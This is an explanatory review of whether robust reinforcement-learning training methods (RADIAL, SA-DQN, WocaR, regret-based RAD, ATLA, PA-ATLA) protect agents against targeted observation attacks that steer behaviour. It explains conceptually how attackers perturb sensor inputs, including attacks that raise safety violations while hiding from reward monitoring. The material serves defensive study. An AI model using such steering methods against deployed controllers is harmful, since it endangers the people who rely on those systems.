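# Does robust reinforcement-learning training protect against targeted as well as untargeted observation attacks?

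## Targeted and untargeted attacks on an agent's observations

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a score for how well it is doing, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher scores. Such agents play video games, control robots and manage energy use. Because an agent chooses its actions based on what it observes, an attacker can change its behaviour by slightly altering those observations, for example by tampering with a sensor or changing a few pixels, without touching the agent or its environment. This is called an observation attack. An untargeted attack aims only to make the agent do badly, while a targeted attack aims to make it do something in particular. Researchers have developed several ways of training agents to withstand observation attacks, mostly with untargeted attacks in mind,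 and they disagree about how much these methods help against targeted ones.

### Policy, reward and return

One of the agents that Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) set out to steer in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* is a simulated robot arm that has learned to open a window. At each time step, the arm's controller receives a list of numbers describing the situation and picks a movement according to its policy, $\pi$, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when it observes state $s$. After each action, the environment returns a reward, which for this arm reflects progress towards opening the window.

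The return is the total reward over a whole attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. If the gripper is already on the handle, pushing the right way has a high Q-value and letting go has a lower one. Some attackers use Q-values to find which wrong action would lower the agent's expected return most.

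### The model of an observation attack

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, which most of the theory uses. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and a rule for how each action changes the state. An SA-MDP adds an attacker $\nu$ and, for every true state $s$, a set $B(s)$ of false states that the attacker may show the agent instead. In most experiments, $B(s)$ contains every state whose components are all within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, where $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget.

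One time step then runs as follows.

1. The environment is in the true state $s$. The attacker sees $s$ and picks a false state $\hat s$ from $B(s)$.
2. The agent sees only $\hat s$ and chooses an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$.
3. The environment moves on from $s$, not from $\hat s$, and the reward depends on what really happened.

Agent and attacker together therefore behave like a single agent with a different policy, the composed policy

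$$(\pi\circ\nu)(a|s) = \sum_{\hat s \in B(s)} \nu(\hat s|s)\,\pi(a|\hat s).$$

The formula also shows that an attacker can change the agent's action only by choosing which nearby observation the agent sees. If the arm would push the window open in response to every state in $B(s)$, no attacker within the budget can stop it from pushing at that moment.

Budgets from different papers are not directly comparable. Yamabe and colleagues allowed $\varepsilon = 0.3$ after rescaling every observation component by its normal spread. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) sets the limit in raw coordinates, so each environment needs its own limit.

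An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that does not choose actions at random. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with an attacker present, an agent without memory may have no best policy and may do better by acting at random. In their three-state example, the policy that is best without an attacker earns nothing under attack, while a random policy earns some reward that the attacker cannot affect. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent that remembers past observations can outperform any memoryless one because it can detect patterns in the false states. Most of the defences at issue train memoryless agents.

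### What the attacker wants

Nothing so far depends on the attacker's purpose. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker a reward function $g$ of their own and defined the attack problem as the choice of $\nu$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, g(s_t,a_t,r_t)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's own reward. Each goal is then a choice of $g$:

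- to lower the agent's return, set $g = -r$;
- to induce a chosen action, set $g = 1$ whenever the agent takes it and 0 otherwise;
- to bring the agent to a chosen destination, set $g = 1$ on arrival, by whatever route;
- to impose a whole behaviour, set $g = 1$ whenever the agent's action matches what a target policy would do in the true state.

McMahan and colleagues formulated the return-lowering and whole-behaviour cases, and the other two follow the same pattern. An untargeted attack is thus the special case in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. A defence that limited every possible attacker's gain would also limit an untargeted attacker's, but limiting the untargeted attacker's gain does not guarantee any protection against the others.

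How much the two goals differ depends on the task. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, describe a robot that collects coins in a place where there is also a bomb. An attacker who minimises the robot's return leads it away from the coins, but if the reward does not register the bomb, that attacker has no reason to make the robot walk into it. Yamabe and colleagues give the example of an attacker who slows a self-driving car at a particular crossing to cause congestion, or diverts it to a particular shop. Similarly, for the window arm, the reward for closing a window is not just the negative of the reward for opening one, so an attacker who only wants the arm to fail could just make it wave about in the air.

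Papers do not use the word "targeted" consistently. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) first train a "deceptive" policy that earns as little reward as possible, then push the victim to imitate it. They call this attack targeted because it has a target policy at every step. For this report's question, however, it is untargeted, because its goal is to minimize the victim's return.

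Untargeted attacks came first. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, February 2017) perturbed the screen images that trained agents saw in four Atari games, and found that changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. A month later, Lin, Hong and colleagues (*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2017) did comparable damage while attacking a quarter as often, and added an "enchanting" attack that lured agents to a chosen game state more than 70% of the time. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (*CopyCAT*, 2019) then targeted whole behaviours, making Atari agents follow an outside policy chosen by the attacker.

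### Planning ahead, and what the attacker can see

Many early attacks worked one step at a time. At each observation, the attacker computed the small change that would best shift the current action, usually using the gradients of the agent's network. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019) describes such methods as a first-order approximation of an optimal attack, since they do not optimise over whole trajectories.

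Qiaoben and colleagues describe a small grid world where this matters. The agent's best and worst routes pass through the same square, and both require it to move right from it. A one-step untargeted attack pushes the agent away from its preferred action at that square, which also keeps it off the worst route.

Learned attackers avoid this. Once the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment and the false observations as its own actions. McMahan and colleagues proved that the attacker's problem is then a Markov decision process not much larger than the original, so standard reinforcement learning can solve it. The result holds for any $g$, so changing the reward turns a method for training return-lowering attackers into one for training steering attackers.

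The gap between the two kinds of attack can be large. Yamabe and colleagues tried to make the undefended window-opening arm close the window instead. A policy trained directly to close it scores 4,543 on the closing task. Random noise within the budget brought the arm to 947, and a one-step attack with full access to its network brought it to 1,666. A learned attacker without that access reached 4,505. In the opposite direction, no attack got an undefended window-closing arm above 566 on the opening task, where the ceiling was 4,508. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to how different the two behaviours are. An agent can therefore be hard to steer towards some goals even without a defence, so a low attack score is evidence for a defence only when an undefended agent scores higher.

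An attacker's access to the agent is separate from its ability to plan. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the agent's network and parameters. Yamabe and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one that sees only the policy's inputs and outputs, and a no-box attacker as one that sees only the inputs. Huang and colleagues instead used "black-box" for an attacker who could train a substitute agent in the same environment. Less access does not reliably mean a weaker attack. Using 20 recorded demonstrations of window-closing in the no-box setting, Yamabe and colleagues still brought the arm to 4,036, well beyond the white-box one-step attack. The attacker in the 2026 work on robot controllers needs even less access during preparation, because it trains on prerecorded safe demonstrations without the victim's participation.

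Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) classify attacks in much the same way in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. They separate short-term goals, which concern how much the attack changes the agent's current decision, from long-term goals, which concern accumulated reward. Both kinds of goal can be untargeted or targeted. An attack that only pushes the agent off its usual action has an untargeted short-term goal, and it does not necessarily produce the lowest return.

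### Measuring how far an action moves

Much of the argument about defences depends on how much a false observation changes the agent's action probabilities. Two measures of this change appear repeatedly. Suppose the arm has just two actions, push and pull. On the true observation, it pushes with probability 0.9 and pulls with probability 0.1. On a false observation within the budget, it pushes with probability 0.6 and pulls with probability 0.4.

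Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{TV} = \tfrac12\big(|0.9-0.6| + |0.1-0.4|\big) = 0.3.$$

It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no action in common. It also limits what an attacker can gain. If the attacker's reward for a single action lies between 0 and 1, showing this false observation can raise the expected reward by at most 0.3, whichever action the attacker prefers. The gain over a whole attempt is harder to bound, because a changed action changes the state and the effects build up.

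Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weights the logarithm of the probability ratios instead:

$$D_{KL} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.226.$$

Unlike total variation, the KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions gives about 0.311. It has a simple formula for the bell-shaped action distributions common in robot control, whereas total variation is awkward to compute for most distributions. Zhang and colleagues link the two through the inequality $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, so training that keeps the KL divergence small also keeps total variation small. In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.336, slightly above the actual total variation of 0.3.

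### Two meanings of robustness

An agent's clean reward is what it earns on its own task with no attack, and its retained reward is what it earns on that task under attack. The attack reward is what the attacked agent earns on the attacker's task, so a higher figure means more successful steering. An agent is robust to untargeted attacks if its retained reward is high, and robust to steering if its attack reward is low.

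An attack can lower an agent's reward without producing the behavior the attacker wants. For example, a false observation may leave an arm flailing, so that it loses its own reward but does not close the window. An attack can also succeed with little loss of reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested attacks on teams of agents trained to respect safety limits. The attacks had to raise the cost of safety violations while keeping any loss of task reward within a set tolerance. In the experiments, safety costs rose sharply while task reward held up, so someone monitoring only the reward would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

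A successful targeted attack can even increase retained reward. Hussenot and colleagues steered agents towards a stronger player's policy, so that a successful attack would raise the score. They also cautioned that matching the target's individual actions most of the time does not guarantee matching its overall behaviour, so attack reward over a whole attempt is more informative. That reward still depends on the attacker. For example, the window arm's attack rewards of 1,666 and 4,505 came from different attacks on the same undefended agent. A low attack reward against a one-step attacker is therefore little evidence of how an agent would fare against a learned one.

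Views differ on whether training that keeps retained reward high under untargeted attack also keeps attack reward low when the attacker has some other aim. One view is that it does if the training makes the agent's actions steady. Smoothness regularisation penalises large changes of action under small changes of observation, and an attacker has little influence over an agent that barely reacts to false observations, whatever the attacker wants. Another view is that protecting reward does not prevent steering, because an attacker can pick a behaviour that hardly affects the agent's reward. A third is that an agent resists only the sort of attack it has trained against, which makes the choice of opponent in adversarial training decisive. These views overlap, and Yamabe and colleagues, for instance, think that steady actions protect against steering and that defences built around reward do not.

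## The view that protecting reward does not prevent steering

Most defences against observation attacks aim to keep the agent's reward high. Yamabe and colleagues argue that these defences can fail to prevent steering, because an attacker can choose a target policy without regard to the agent's reward, and the agent may lose little or no reward when steered towards it. Their example is a system that recommends products and earns reward when users are satisfied. If two products would please a user about equally, an attacker paid to promote one of them can make the system recommend it every time, with little effect on user satisfaction.

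Steering can even raise the agent's reward, which was the aim in *CopyCAT*. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in Space Invaders, the attacked agent's score rose substantially and came close to the average of the stronger player it was imitating. Yamabe and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated walking robots. They stopped training early to mimic a designer limiting a car's speed for safety, then attacked the robots to push them past the limit. The reward of an undefended four-legged robot rose from 3,027 to 4,681, and that of a one-legged hopper from 1,405 to 3,198.

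In principle, a defender could train against steering directly by minimising the most that false observations can increase the attacker's reward. Yamabe and colleagues formulate this objective but point out that it requires the attacker's reward function, which the defender does not have. The defender does know the reward of an untargeted attacker, which is the negative of the agent's own, and reward-based defences solve the problem for that attacker. These defences use reward in different ways, so they differ in how well they protect against other attackers.

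### RADIAL-DQN and the weighting of overlaps

A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates a Q-value for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. To change the action, an attacker has to find a false observation that raises another action's estimate above that of the agent's usual choice. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, a training method whose DQN version keeps these estimates apart, more strongly where more reward is at stake.

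For every action $y$, the method first computes a lower bound $\underline{Q}(y)$ and an upper bound $\overline{Q}(y)$ on the estimated value that hold for all observations within the attack budget. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each input to the network with a range and computes the resulting range of outputs layer by layer. This takes little compute, but the bounds are usually wider than the true range, because the calculation lets every input to a layer take its worst value at the same time, even when no single observation could produce that combination. If the lower bound of the usual action $a$ is above the upper bounds of all the other actions, no attacker within the budget can change the action.

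Where the bounds do not separate in this way, RADIAL adds a penalty. Write $Q_{\text{diff}}(y)$ for the gap $Q(a)-Q(y)$ between the usual action and an alternative, taken as zero if negative. The overlap is

$$\text{Ovl}(y)=\max\big(0,\ \overline{Q}(y)-\underline{Q}(a)+\tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\big),$$

and the penalty for the state is

$$\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\cdot\text{Ovl}(y).$$

The term $\tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}(y)$ is a safety margin, so the penalty disappears only when the bounds are far enough apart. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary DQN loss and this penalty, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the Atari experiments.

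The outer factor $Q_{\text{diff}}(y)$ is the one that matters for steering. It makes the penalty for overlap small when two actions have similar values and zero when their values are equal. Oikarinen and colleagues chose this deliberately because "taking a different but equally good action under perturbation is not a problem". That is correct if only the score matters, but not if an attacker has a use for the other action.

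The versions of RADIAL for other learning algorithms share this property. For A3C, which outputs action probabilities instead of Q-values, the weight is the gap in probability between the two actions. For PPO, a standard method for training robot controllers, the penalty instead raises the guaranteed probability of actions that turned out better than average and lowers the highest possible probability of actions that turned out worse. It weights each action by how much better or worse than average it was, so an average action gets almost no weight.

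### Left, Right and Stop

Suppose an agent can go Left, go Right or Stop, with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 2, and an attack can shift each estimate by up to 3 in either direction. The agent usually goes Left.

| Action | Q-value | Bounds | Gap from Left | Margin | Overlap | RADIAL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 7 to 13 | – | – | – | – |
| Right | 9.9 | 6.9 to 12.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.95 | about 0.6 |
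| Stop | 2 | −1 to 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

Stop's estimate can never exceed 5 and Left's can never fall below 7, so no attacker can make this agent stop. Stop's penalty of 16 therefore comes entirely from the margin. Right's estimate can reach 12.9, so the bounds do not rule out a switch from Left to Right, but Right's penalty is less than a twenty-fifth of Stop's.

Training would narrow the bounds, which at first helps against both. Once they have narrowed from ±3 to ±2, Stop has its full margin and its penalty is zero. To rule out Right, the bounds would have to narrow to less than ±0.05. Beyond ±2, only Right's penalty favors further narrowing, and it has a weight of 0.1, compared with 8 for Stop's. Because that weight is so small, training may well leave the overlap with Right in place and use the network's capacity for playing well.

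SA-DQN, from Zhang and colleagues, instead applies a hinge loss to the same bounds, penalising the strongest rival action until it falls a fixed distance below the usual one. The strongest rival here is Right, whose upper bound is 5.9 above Left's lower bound. Stop's upper bound is already 2 below Left's lower bound, which satisfies the fixed distance of 1 that Oikarinen and colleagues give for SA-DQN. SA-DQN therefore penalises Right first, at full strength however little reward separates Right from Left. If Left and Right are two routes to the same place and the attacker is waiting on the right-hand one, the SA-DQN penalty discourages the switch the attacker wants, while the RADIAL penalty hardly does.

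Oikarinen and colleagues consider this feature of SA-DQN a defect. If the true values of two actions differ by 0.1, the network can only place their Q-values a full point apart by exaggerating the difference, and in an episode of the game Freeway they found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values. Such errors only do harm if the agent just has to score well. They may help against steering, since an exaggerated gap between the Q-values of Left and Right is harder to close with a small change to the observation.

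Simply raising RADIAL's margin is not a solution either. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised it from half the gap to three quarters of it, the agent's score without an attack fell from 44,495 to 4,870 in RoadRunner and from 1,349.5 to 896 in BankHeist. They think the stricter requirement made the policy collapse into a simpler one. A larger margin would also have little effect on Right, because both the margin and the weight shrink with the gap.

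### Measuring robustness by the worst reward

Oikarinen and colleagues also put reward ahead of steadiness when they evaluate their agents. Earlier work reported the share of steps with an action certificate, a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the action. They object that a high share does not guarantee a high reward, since a single changed action early on can send the agent down an entirely different path. They instead propose a measure called Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which is calculated by playing through an episode.

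1. At each step, use the bounds to list every action that an attacker might be able to induce.
2. From that list, take the action with the lowest Q-value (or the lowest probability, for agents that output probabilities).
3. Add up the rewards until the episode ends.

If the agent and environment are both deterministic, an exhaustive search over all sequences of induced actions would give a true lower bound on the agent's reward, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with episode length. The greedy version needs only one pass. In a small Freeway test where exhaustive search was feasible, the two agreed exactly at three of five attack budgets. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy measure was too high in the remaining 3.

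The Pong results show that an agent can have a perfect worst-case score and still leave room for an attacker to influence its actions. At a budget of 1/255 per pixel, the RADIAL-DQN agent had a Greedy Worst-Case Reward of 21, the highest possible score, but its action was certified not to change at only 89.4% of steps. For the A3C version, the figures were 21 and 75.5%. The bounds therefore left a different action possible at roughly 11% of steps for the first agent and 25% for the second, yet the agents lost no points when they always took the lowest-valued action the bounds allowed. Because the bounds are loose, an attacker might not be able to induce all of those actions, and it is not obvious what anyone would gain by moving a Pong paddle when the move doesn't affect the score.

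The objection to counting certificates also applies to steering, where it counts against RADIAL. If changing one early action can put the agent on a different path, a steering attacker may need only one early state where two actions are nearly tied. Measuring this attack would require changing only the second step of the procedure, which would take the inducible action closest to what the target policy would do and add up the attacker's reward instead of the agent's.

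### WocaR and smoothing where the stakes are high

RADIAL treats each step separately. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposed WocaR, which takes later steps into account. Its motivating example is an agent walking home near a bomb. Two paths earn the same reward when nobody interferes, but one passes close to the bomb, where a slight deviation is disastrous. Making the agent's actions steadier reduces the chance of such a deviation. WocaR also teaches the agent to take the safer path.

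It begins with the set of actions an attacker can induce in a state $s$,

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s)=\{a:\ \pi(\hat s)=a\ \text{ for some } \hat s\in B(s)\}.$$

Ordinary Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. WocaR trains a second estimate, $\underline{Q}$, that assumes the attacker will choose the next action from this set:

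$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to the worst-case value, the lowest return that any attacker within the budget can force on the agent. In practice, they use bounds on the network's output to compute a slightly larger set than $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}$, so the estimate tends to be too low. The method learns from experience the agent has already collected and does not require training an attacker.

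Two further terms use these quantities. One moves the policy towards actions with a high worst-case value. The other is a smoothness penalty, which multiplies the largest change in the action distribution that a false observation can cause by a weight for the importance of the state,

$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

In Pong, states have the highest weight when the ball is close to the agent's paddle. When the ball is far away, all actions lead to much the same result, so the weight is low.

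The set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}$ is the same whatever the attacker's goal. Reward enters only afterwards, through the minimum and the weight. Suppose an attacker can induce Left or Right in the next state, and the worst-case values equal the Q-values in the earlier example. The minimum is then 9.9 instead of 10, so the update barely penalizes that state. If the attacker could induce Left or Stop, the minimum would be 2, and the agent would learn to avoid the state.

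An agent can therefore raise its worst-case value in two ways. Shrinking the set of inducible actions protects against every attacker. Keeping to states in which all the inducible actions are about equally good protects only the reward, and it may even help a steering attacker, because steering the agent in those states barely lowers its reward. For example, on the path that stays clear of the bomb, an attacker can push the agent around without lowering its reward. And if the bomb does not affect the reward at all, as in the coin-collecting example of Bai and colleagues, nothing in WocaR favors one path over the other.

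The smoothness penalty makes up for some of this. It has one weight for each state, whereas RADIAL weights each pair of actions separately. When Left, Right and Stop are all available, $w(s)=10-2=8$, and that weight applies to a switch from Left to Right as well as to a switch from Left to Stop, so the presence of a disastrous option also protects against the harmless switch. Without Stop, the state is a fork between two good routes, and the weight drops to 0.1. WocaR should therefore resist steering in states where some available action would lose a lot of reward, and offer little resistance elsewhere. An attacker whose goal requires changing actions in those high-stakes states would face the full penalty, while one who can wait for a fork between good routes would not. Yamabe and colleagues describe WocaR as partial smoothing and measured partial protection, which fits this account.

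### Regret-based training

In a third approach, the agent is free to change its actions so long as the changes do no damage. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as the difference between what a policy earns without an attacker and what it earns with one,

$$\text{regret}=V^{\pi}-V^{\pi,\nu},$$

where $V$ is the expected return and $\nu$ the attacker. The ideal policy would minimise the largest regret any attacker can cause. Computing that directly would mean checking every possible attacker, and the quantity does not break down into steps in the way that Q-learning requires. Belaire and colleagues therefore minimise an approximation, which at an observed state $z$ with nearby states $N(z)$ is

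$$\delta(z)=R(z,\pi(z))-\min_{s\in N(z)}R(s,\pi(z))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(z')].$$

The first two terms give the immediate reward that the chosen action would lose if the true state were the least favourable neighbour of the observed one. The last adds the same quantity for later steps. An agent that minimises the total avoids situations in which a small perception error would lose it a lot of reward. Belaire and colleagues give the example of a car that leaves other vehicles enough room to allow for errors in its distance sensor. Their methods, called RAD, include versions built on DQN-style learning (RAD-DRN) and PPO (RAD-PPO), and one that trains against a series of increasingly capable attackers (RAD-CHT).

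An attacker can completely control an agent's behavior without causing any regret. Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination through either of two equally long corridors and has learned to use the left one. An attacker who wants it in the right one alters what it sees at the fork, and it goes right every time. The attack fully succeeds, but the robot's return is unchanged, so its regret is zero. The action distribution at the fork has moved by 1 in total variation distance, which is the maximum. The approximation does not help, because if the rewards in the two corridors are the same, each of its terms is zero too. Where steering raises the agent's score, as in Space Invaders, regret is negative, and the attack looks better than no attack.

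An experiment by Belaire and colleagues comes close to showing in practice that protecting reward does not prevent steering. On a simulated highway, the agent earned reward for time spent in the fast lane without a collision, and an attacker intervened only at selected moments. The researchers recorded the agent's final score and how often an intervention changed its action. Without an attack, every method scored about 22.

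| Method | Attacks that changed the action | Score under attack | Attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 5% | 4.16 | 6 |
| RAD-PPO | 10% | 18 | 7 |
| WocaR | 12% | 6.63 | 6 |
| RAD-DRN | 40% | 9.9 | 6 |
| RAD-CHT | 60% | 20.1 | 8 |

The RAD-CHT agent changed its action in most of the attacks but lost less than a tenth of its score. The RADIAL agent almost never changed its action but lost about four fifths of its score. Retained reward is evidently not a reliable measure of how much an attacker has influenced an agent's actions.

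There were only six to eight attempts per method, and the percentages must be averages over several episodes, since 5% of six attempts is less than one. The attacker was also trying to lower the score rather than cause a particular behaviour, and a changed action is not necessarily the one an attacker would want. Still, an attacker who wanted the car in a certain lane would have a much better starting point against RAD-CHT than against RADIAL. Belaire and colleagues describe their policies as seeking robust trajectories instead of robust single-step action distributions, and steering works through single-step actions.

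### How often steering is cheap

Defenders of reward-based training can reply that deviations with no loss of reward are the exception, because designers have already penalised many of the outcomes an attacker might want. A self-driving car loses a great deal of reward in a collision, so a method that protects its reward also protects it against an attacker who wants a collision. A designer who foresees some other harm can write it into the reward. The reply is weakest for harms that fall on someone else, such as congestion at a crossing, or that involve favouring one acceptable option over another, as with the recommended products. Designers are unlikely to list all of these in advance.

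In the main experiments of Yamabe and colleagues, the attacker's task was always the opposite of the agent's own, such as closing the window when the arm was trained to open it. The attacker's success should therefore greatly reduce the agent's reward, and a defence that really limited the loss of reward under any attack within the budget would have prevented most of that steering. Where reward-based defences failed in those tests, the failure cannot be explained only by their lack of protection against deviations that lose little reward. They must also have failed to protect reward, at least against that kind of attack. The experiments hardly test the case where this section's argument is strongest, in which the attacker's target does not reduce the agent's reward.

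Small losses also add up. In the example, switching to Right loses 0.1 if the agent behaves normally afterwards, but an attacker who imposes a whole behaviour may have to change the action at every step. If each change loses at most $d$, the total discounted loss is at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. With $d=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 10, the entire value of the state. Steering through a long series of slightly worse actions can therefore lose as much reward as a single disaster. WocaR's worst-case estimate includes this accumulated loss because it carries losses back from later steps, while RADIAL's penalty omits it because it is computed one step at a time. Neither method stops an attacker who needs only one switch, at a fork.

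RADIAL also makes agents steadier in practice than its loss would suggest, given that the loss tolerates overlap between similar actions. At the training budget of 1/255, Oikarinen and colleagues report certificates for 98.1% of RADIAL-DQN's actions in BankHeist, 99.4% in RoadRunner and 99.8% in Freeway, compared with 97.6%, 60.2% and 100% for SA-DQN, which has a stricter loss. RADIAL-DQN was clearly less steady only in Pong, at 89.4% against 100%. A likely reason for its steadiness is that all the Q-values come out of the same network layers. Making those layers less sensitive to protect against actions that would lose a lot of reward narrows the bounds on every action's Q-value, as in the step from ±3 to ±2 in the example. The two losses differ in the way the example shows, but the trained agents may not differ by as much, or even in the same direction.

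Those certificates hold only for the budget used to compute them. Liang and colleagues found that at three times the training budget, a learned attacker, the strongest reward-lowering one they tried, cut RADIAL-DQN's score in BankHeist from 1,178 to 508 and SA-DQN's from 1,245 to 489. An attacker with that budget can change both agents' actions, but this does not establish whether it could also choose where they go.

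### The missing test

A limited search found no published test of RADIAL-DQN or SA-DQN against an attack that targets a whole behaviour, though such a test would settle much of this question. The existing tests measure the agent's own reward. Zhang and colleagues evaluated SA-DQN with untargeted projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts a perturbation in small steps to push the agent off its usual action. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same kind of attack on RADIAL-DQN in their main Atari experiments. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) attacked both agents with a more capable learned attacker in RoadRunner and BankHeist, and also reported episode rewards. Yamabe and colleagues did test robustly trained agents, including WocaR and RAD, against behaviour-targeted attacks, but all of those agents used PPO and none was trained with RADIAL.

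The argument from RADIAL's loss function is about what training rewards, and it does not yet include a measurement of what an attacker could make the trained agent do. A useful test would try to steer RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN toward a target policy that differs from their own mainly where two actions are nearly equal in value, after confirming that the same attack succeeds on an undefended DQN. If the weighting matters as much as the example implies, RADIAL-DQN should follow the target more closely than SA-DQN while keeping as much of its own reward. If the shared layers matter more, the two should resist about equally, and RADIAL-DQN might even resist better in a game like RoadRunner.

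## The view that an agent must train against the attacks it will face

Adversarial training exposes an agent to an attacker during learning so that it practices earning reward despite false observations. Some researchers think this prepares the agent mainly for the attacker it trained against. If so, an agent trained against reward-lowering attackers could still be easy to steer, and a defender worried about steering should train it against a steering attacker.

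### Alternating training with a learned attacker

Later work mostly builds on alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They point out that an agent can be vulnerable even if it doesn't use a neural network. In their example, an agent in a small grid world looks up its best move for each square in a table. Without an attacker it walks straight to its target, but an attacker who can change its observed position to a neighbouring square leads it into a trap again and again. The policy itself is fragile here, so the agent has to learn a different one.

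ATLA trains the agent and an attacker in turn.

1. Freeze the agent and train the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the agent's reward as its own. The attacker outputs a change to the observation, which the method clips to the attack budget.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the agent to earn as much of its own reward as it can from the false observations.
3. Repeat. In the experiments each phase lasted for a single round of updates, so the two learned almost in step.

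Memory helps the agent against a frozen attacker. In the grid world, a policy with a small memory almost eliminated the attacker's effect, so Zhang and colleagues also trained agents whose networks have memory.

ATLA's main result, now several years old, concerns untargeted attacks on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The worst of six types of attack cut an undefended agent's reward from 5,687 to −872, while the best ATLA agent, which also had memory and a smoothness penalty, still earned 3,765. A plain ATLA agent with neither addition earned 33, and one with memory alone earned 716. SA-PPO, which adds smoothness regularisation to PPO and uses no learned attacker, earned 2,511. Plain ATLA did worse than SA-PPO in all four environments tested, so the added memory and smoothness penalty seem to account for much of ATLA's strength in this comparison.

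### PA-ATLA and a stronger opponent

ATLA's attacker must produce a complete false observation at every step, such as 111 numbers for Ant or a whole image for a video game. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* splits this task in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses which way to shift the agent's policy, for instance towards a particular action. An "actor" then uses the agent's network to find the perturbation within the budget that shifts the policy furthest in that direction. The director usually has far fewer options to explore than an attacker that learns whole observations, and the paper proves that the split does not rule out the best attack. This attack is called PA-AD, and ATLA training with PA-AD as the opponent is called PA-ATLA.

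In earlier Ant experiments, the best ATLA agent earned a reward of 3,765 under the kind of attacker it had trained with, but only 220 under PA-AD. The PA-ATLA agent kept 2,986 under PA-AD. Both attackers had the same goal and budget, so an agent can fail against an unfamiliar attacker even if it has trained against one with the same goal.

Training against the stronger attacker did not always protect against the weaker one. In Ant, the PA-ATLA agent earned a reward of 3,694 against ATLA's attacker, about as much as the ATLA agent did. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, it earned 2,521 against PA-AD but only 1,529 against ATLA's attacker, which it had not trained against.

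### What an agent does not meet in training

An agent trained under attack learns from the true states it reaches and the false observations it receives there, and the attacker influences both. Suppose the easiest way to ruin the window-opening arm's reward is to make it miss the handle. A reward-minimising attacker will learn to cause misses, and the arm will learn to reach the handle anyway. Neither will get much practice at what comes after the arm reaches the handle. An attacker who wants the window closed needs the arm to reach the handle and then push the wrong way, and must cause this with false observations that the arm has hardly ever seen.

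Schott and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that when a method regularises the agent in an environment without attacks, the agent does not explore some states it may enter under attack. With ATLA, the agent does explore under attack, and the attacker changes during training, but every version of that attacker pursues the same goal.

If training maximised the agent's worst-case value, a targeted attack could steer the agent only into behaviour that earned at least that much reward. Training doesn't guarantee this in practice because a learned attacker only approximates the worst possible one, as ATLA's collapse under PA-AD illustrates.

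Belaire and colleagues go further and conclude that adversarially trained agents are robust only to the behaviour they trained against, but their evidence is weaker than the claim. They report that random noise at a budget of 0.15 cut a PA-ATLA agent's reward from 3,449 to 1,564 in Hopper and from 6,289 to 3,414 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The Hopper test used twice the budget used in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, so it changed the strength of the attack as well as its type. The HalfCheetah result is hard to reconcile with that paper, which reports a reward of 6,215 under random noise at the same budget. It is also lower than the 3,840 that paper reports under PA-AD, although random noise should not do more damage than an attack optimised to do damage.

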